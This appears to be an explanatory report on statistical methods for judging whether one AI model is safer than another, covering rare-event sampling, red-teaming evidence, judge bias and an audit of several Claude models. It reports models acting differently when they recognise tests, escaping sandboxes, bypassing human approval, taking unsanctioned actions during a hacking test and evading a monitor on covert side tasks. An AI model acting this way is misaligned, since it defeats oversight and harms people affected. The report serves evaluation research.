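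Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response from fewer samples. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activations, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

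The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also estimates the risk for one request at a time, and harmless-looking changes in wording can shift that risk by orders of magnitude. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the original model and puts more of its compute into partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare behavior. However, it describes the field as at an early stage.

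### Tests that separate safe from unsafe models

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence when the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent.

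A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, even five independent failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. Evaluators therefore have to estimate both rates, by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports even the success rate against unsafe models. The percentages here are illustrative.

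### Evidence from deployment

Developers can also test a model on real conversations before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next response. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of harmful content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the test of difficult prompts did so in 7. The method using real conversations also predicted both increases in extremist responses, but greatly underestimated their size.

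The method can still be badly wrong. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, but the actual rate was 35.2. With about 700,000 responses, the researchers could expect to notice new kinds of misbehavior only when they occurred more than roughly 3 times per 100,000, even if their audit caught every kind that appeared at least ten times. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample that size.

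Evidence collected after release can tighten a loose bound. US regulators relied on this in guidance on heart risks from diabetes drugs that they issued in 2008 and withdrew in 2020. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another trial once the drug was on sale. A similar rule could work for flattery or bad advice from AI models, but not for behaviors where the first failure could kill many people.

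### What a developer can still claim

When none of this provides enough evidence, a developer can still publish an upper bound on each model's rate. For the invented models, it could say that neither gave a response scoring 10 on any of the 200 prompts. It could add that each model's rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.5 percent if the prompts are unrelated, but that the test can't show which rate is lower. If the behavior may be too rare for any feasible test, Kaur recommends that the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

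## From a measured difference to the claim that one model is safer

Concluding that one model is safer than another takes more than a measured difference on a test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the old one. The higher survival rate is a fact about the trial, but inferring that similar patients would also do better on the new treatment requires statistics. Calling the new treatment superior also requires a value judgment, because side effects and costs matter too, and three-year survival may not be the right thing to measure.

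The claim that one AI model is safer than another needs a value judgment too. It rests on five premises:

1. The evaluator measured both models in the same way.
2. The difference exceeds the margin, with adequate certainty.
3. No regression on another behavior outweighs it.
4. Behavior in the test predicts behavior in use.
5. Wider use or greater capability doesn't cancel the gain.

The statistics covered so far mostly concern the premise about the margin. A developer can establish it with a very precise test and still be wrong about the other premises.

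### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89 percent for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for an established attack. But they collected 392 responses per request for their attack and judged only the one that looked most successful, while they collected one response per request for the established attack. A model that responds harmfully to a request 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one harmful response in 392 attempts.

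Chouldechova and colleagues gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests, 50 times each, without any attack. For 83 percent of the requests, their judge flagged at least one of the 50 responses. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had a reported success rate of 88 percent, though with a slightly different judge.

Comparing rates for different numbers of attempts can also reverse which model looks safer. Anthropic reports results from Gray Swan's prompt injection test for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.1 percent against Fable 5.1. With 15 attempts, the rates were 4.8 and 1.0 percent. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded roughly four to five times as often in both cases, but Opus 5 would look safer if someone compared its rate for one attempt with Fable 5.1's rate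 for 15.

It can also be unclear which model a rate describes. When a safety classifier detects cybersecurity content, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, attacks succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.7 percent on Opus 5. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57 percent of those sent to Opus 5. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier because they hadn't triggered the classifier. A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios reversed the order, with success rates of 57 percent for Fable 5.1 and 91 percent for Opus 5. These rates matter to users, who get the combined system, but they are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

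The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a benchmark listed as forbidden political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Of the others, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. On prompts like these, a model that gives sensible answers looks less safe than one that refuses.

Kaur reads the paper as finding that valid comparisons are rare. The paper argues mainly from examples, so it doesn't establish how rare they are.

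### Judges that treat two models differently

Using the same judge for both models isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes on each. The rate that an evaluator measures is, on average,

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught × true rate) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both respond harmfully half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's responses, but the measured rates of harmful responses are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, but catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent for the second system.

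Wrongly flagged responses matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose two models both respond harmfully 2 percent of the time and the judge catches 90 percent of those responses. If the judge also wrongly flags 1 percent of the new model's harmless responses and 3 percent of the old model's, the measured rates are 2.8 and 4.7 percent. The developer could then announce 41 percent fewer harmful responses from a model that is no safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

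A judge can also change between tests. In the October 2026 study *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same research proposals. The newer judges were not consistently stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations on the main set of 220 proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small constructed set, but chance could explain the difference between them on the main set. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal.

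If an evaluator scored the old invented model with one judge and the new model with that judge's successor, a shift as large as Qwen's would move the difference by almost 0.6 points, nearly three times the size of the observed −0.20. Rescoring the old model's saved responses with the new judge avoids this, but the judge's version can still affect the result if the shift depends on the response. For example, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones.

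The study recommends about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples before switching judges. If most scores land on one value, the evaluator should not use the new judge. If the order of the examples changes more than it does when the same judge scores them twice, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores only move up or down together, a correction is enough. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data. The Mistral update that failed on proposals still worked on code reviews, so safety evaluators would have to repeat the check on their own transcripts.

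Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to estimate judge bias and the difference between models at the same time. Their method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian version of the cumulative-logit model. Each score depends on an underlying quantity:

underlying score = baseline + judge effect + model effect + judge-by-model effect.

The judge effect is how harsh a judge is on all models, so it cancels out when two models are compared. The comparison can still be biased by the judge-by-model effect, which is how much harsher or more lenient the judge is on one model in particular. Estimating this effect requires scores from at least one other judge, ideally people. Suppose people also scored the invented responses and gave both models an average of 2.5. The judge's averages were 2.30 for the old model and 2.10 for the new one, so it would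 have been too lenient by 0.2 points on the old model and 0.4 on the new one. That 0.2-point difference in leniency would account for the whole improvement.

Dubois and colleagues use simulated data, which illustrates the method but can't show how biased real judges are. They mention a common region of practical equivalence (ROPE) of 0.1 standard deviations either side of zero. In the invented data, this would allow a bias of 0.17 points, which is most of the observed difference, so it would be better to derive the limit from the margin.

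Estimating the judge-by-model effect precisely takes many human labels. If the gap between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 labelled responses per model give an interval of about ±0.28. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 770 responses per model, nearly four times as many as the invented test contains. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, notes that it also works for pass-or-fail results and counts of mistakes.

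### Whether test behavior predicts behavior in use

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose two models both average 2.0 on a harm test. The first behaves the same way everywhere, while the second recognizes half of the scenarios as tests and averages 1.2 on those and 2.8 on the rest. If real use resembles the scenarios the second model didn't recognize, it will average 2.8 there and the first will still average 2.0. More prompts would make the test averages more precise, but the tie would still be misleading.

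Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model seemed to regard a situation as fake and complied with a harmful request. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way the bias goes and has to estimate it separately for each model.

Tests can also fail to predict how a model behaves in use because they leave out the situations that cause trouble. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior in its automated tests as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real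 people and organizations in 9 runs (21 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent).

This is consistent with the low average, which covers many kinds of situation, but it would have been hard to predict from that average. The 43 runs include only one of the two models, so they are not evidence that Mythos 5 is less safe than Opus 4.8.

### Exposure and capability

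A model that fails less often can still cause more harm in total if people use it more. In the invented example, the new model's flagged rate is 0.60 times the old one's, so the number of flagged responses would rise if people sent it such requests more than 1.67 times as often as they sent them to the old model. The new model can be safer per conversation even then, just as a car with fewer deaths per mile is safer even if its owner drives more. But a developer who claims that a release will reduce total harm has to account for how much people will use the model.

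Capability matters for both claims, because a more capable model can do more damage in a single failure. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned by a significant margin. The same card states that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company had released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore makes separate claims about what its models could do covertly, how misaligned they are, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

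### The Mythos 5.1 audit

In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" from Opus 5, based on its automated behavioral audit. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the same audit. Opus 5 is a demanding comparison, since in July Anthropic had called it the company's most aligned model to date on this audit. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the successor to Mythos 5.1 on November 9.

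Two investigator models, Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards, each ran the audit's conversation scenarios once on every tested model. They could play users, simulate tools and restart conversations. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Anthropic calculates the overall score by averaging a separate rating for "misaligned behavior", not by combining the scores for individual behaviors. This rating covers both help with misuse and harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative.

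Anthropic describes the individual results for Mythos 5.1 roughly as follows:

| Behavior | Compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior overall | Slightly worse | Better |
| Accepting claims of authorization it can't verify | Worse | Similar |
| Bypassing human approval | Slightly worse | Better |
| Thinking that is illegible or doesn't match its output | Slightly worse | Better |
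| Trying to escape its sandbox | Similar | Better |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Better | Better |
| Inventing the contents of files or messages | Better | Better |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Better | Better |

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic measured the models in the same way. The models faced the same scenario descriptions, although the conversations diverged because the investigators reacted to each model's responses. Anthropic names the judge it used "while evaluating Mythos 5.1" but doesn't say outright that the same judge rescored the older models, though this seems likely because their scores appear in the same charts. Comparing scores from different system cards would be less reliable, because Anthropic has added scenarios and metrics since the earlier ones.

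The judge is a bigger concern, because Mythos 5 scored its own transcripts. If it scored them too leniently, the real improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is larger than the audit suggests. If it also scored its close relative Mythos 5.1 more leniently than Opus 5, the real regression relative to Opus 5 is larger too. Anthropic tested whether its models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5 showed no clear bias, while Mythos 5.1 showed a bias of about 0.1 points out of 10. But this test doesn't show whether Mythos 5 grades some Claude models more leniently than others, and the audit section doesn't compare the judge's scores with human scores for each model.

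The card gives no margin and shows the averages only as bars with 95 percent intervals. If the scores varied as much as in the invented data, and the two investigations of each scenario had a correlation of 0.25, the roughly 4,100 investigations per model would be enough to distinguish a difference of about 0.06 points from zero. "Slight" might therefore describe a difference that is real but too small to matter. Readers also need an interval for the difference, calculated from matched scenarios.

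Averages also don't show how severe the worst transcripts were. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview, reports an average of about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse. That could happen if 5 percent of transcripts scored 2, or if one in 180 scored 10, with the rest scoring 1 in either case. In 4,100 investigations, the second case would mean about 23 transcripts with the worst possible score.

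Some of the regressions were outside the audit. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than recent Claude models on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, often because it followed instructions to assert conspiracy theories it considered low-harm. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than those models did. Deciding whether these results outweigh the improvement over Mythos 5 requires a judgment about how much each matters.

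Some evidence suggests that the audit predicts behavior in use. Anthropic estimates from monitoring its own staff's use that Fable 5.1 circumvents restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5, which agrees with the audit. Anthropic gives no such estimate for Opus 5. An outside tester found that both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 had read files outside their sandboxes. The tester fixed the flaw that allowed this before running Opus 5, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have done the same.

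Awareness of being tested could also affect the comparison with Opus 5. cheema quotes a later Anthropic analysis of the models' internal activity, in which this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 35 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. If it lowered the harm score by one point in each of those transcripts, the averages would be too low by 0.35 and 0.32, and the difference between the models would hardly change. But if it lowered the Opus 5 scores by only half a point each, the true regression would be 0.19 points larger than measured. cheema argues that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size for the later Mythos 5.2.

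Mythos 5.1's greater capability may also offset part of its improvement over Mythos 5. In one test, models are told to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22 percent of attempts without extended thinking and 13 percent with it, more often than any other model Anthropic has released. Although Mythos 5.1 had improved on Mythos 5 in the audit, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

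Based on the published data, Mythos 5.1 probably scores a little worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on scenarios like those in the audit, when scored by the same judge. The data don't establish that Mythos 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5 or less safe than Opus 5 in general. Anthropic's own sentence is limited to the audit, and its main weakness is that it doesn't give the size of either difference.

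### Whether an overall score can be justified

Any overall score has to weigh behaviors against each other, and statistics can't determine the weights. In Anthropic's audit, the weights come from the judge's instructions, how the judge interprets them, and the mix of scenarios. Adding misuse scenarios would make misuse count for more. Changing the judge could also change the weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats a score as a weighted combination of criteria and found that some judge updates reorder the items being scored.

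The eight invented behaviors from the discussion of multiple testing show how much the weights can matter. With equal weights, the new model improves by 0.23 points on average. But its resistance to shutdown rose by 0.38, and the average improvement disappears if that behavior counts about six times as much as each of the others. Someone who thinks resistance to shutdown is ten times as important would conclude the new model is slightly worse.

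A developer still has to make this trade-off when deciding on a release, and an overall score at least lets them state it openly. A catch-all rating can also include harmful behavior that doesn't fit any of the separate categories.

One way to weight the behaviors is to divide each difference by its margin, which puts the differences on a common scale if a rise equal to the margin is about equally harmful for every behavior. A behavior whose margin is a tenth as large as another's then gets ten times the weight. This assumes that harm rises in proportion to the score, so the most severe responses still need a separate limit that improvements elsewhere can't offset.

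If the new model is better on every behavior, it is better overall under any set of positive weights. When the results are mixed, the developer should publish every score, along with the weight at which the overall conclusion would reverse. An overall score seems justified only as a summary alongside that information. In the comparison with Opus 5, for example, a company that wants its coding agent to obey explicit constraints could reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1, while someone worried about misuse could prefer Opus 5.

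### Sentences a developer could publish

All but the first of these examples use the invented harm test. The first uses a larger improvement because the test's estimate of −0.20 isn't enough to support its claim. Each example assumes that the developer set the margin in advance.

| Conclusion | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Better | "On scenarios like the 40 we tested, the new model's average harm score was 0.70 points lower (90 percent interval 0.43 to 0.97 lower), which exceeds our margin of 0.3." |
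| Equivalent | "The new model's average was 0.20 points lower (90 percent interval from 0.47 lower to 0.07 higher). Any difference is smaller than our margin of 0.5, so we consider the models practically the same on this test." |
| Not worse | "The new model is not worse by 0.3 points or more on this test. We have not shown that it is safer." |
| Inconclusive | "We can't tell whether the models differ by less than 0.3 points. If they are really the same, a test with about 490 prompts would have an 80 percent chance of showing it." |

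The developer should also name the judge and report how its errors differed between the models. To claim that the new model is safer, not just better on this test, the developer would need to add something like: "No other behavior we tested got worse by more than its margin. We found the same improvement in real conversations, and we don't expect the new model's greater capability or wider use to cancel it." If it can't support all of those statements, it should say which ones it can't support and claim only the test result.
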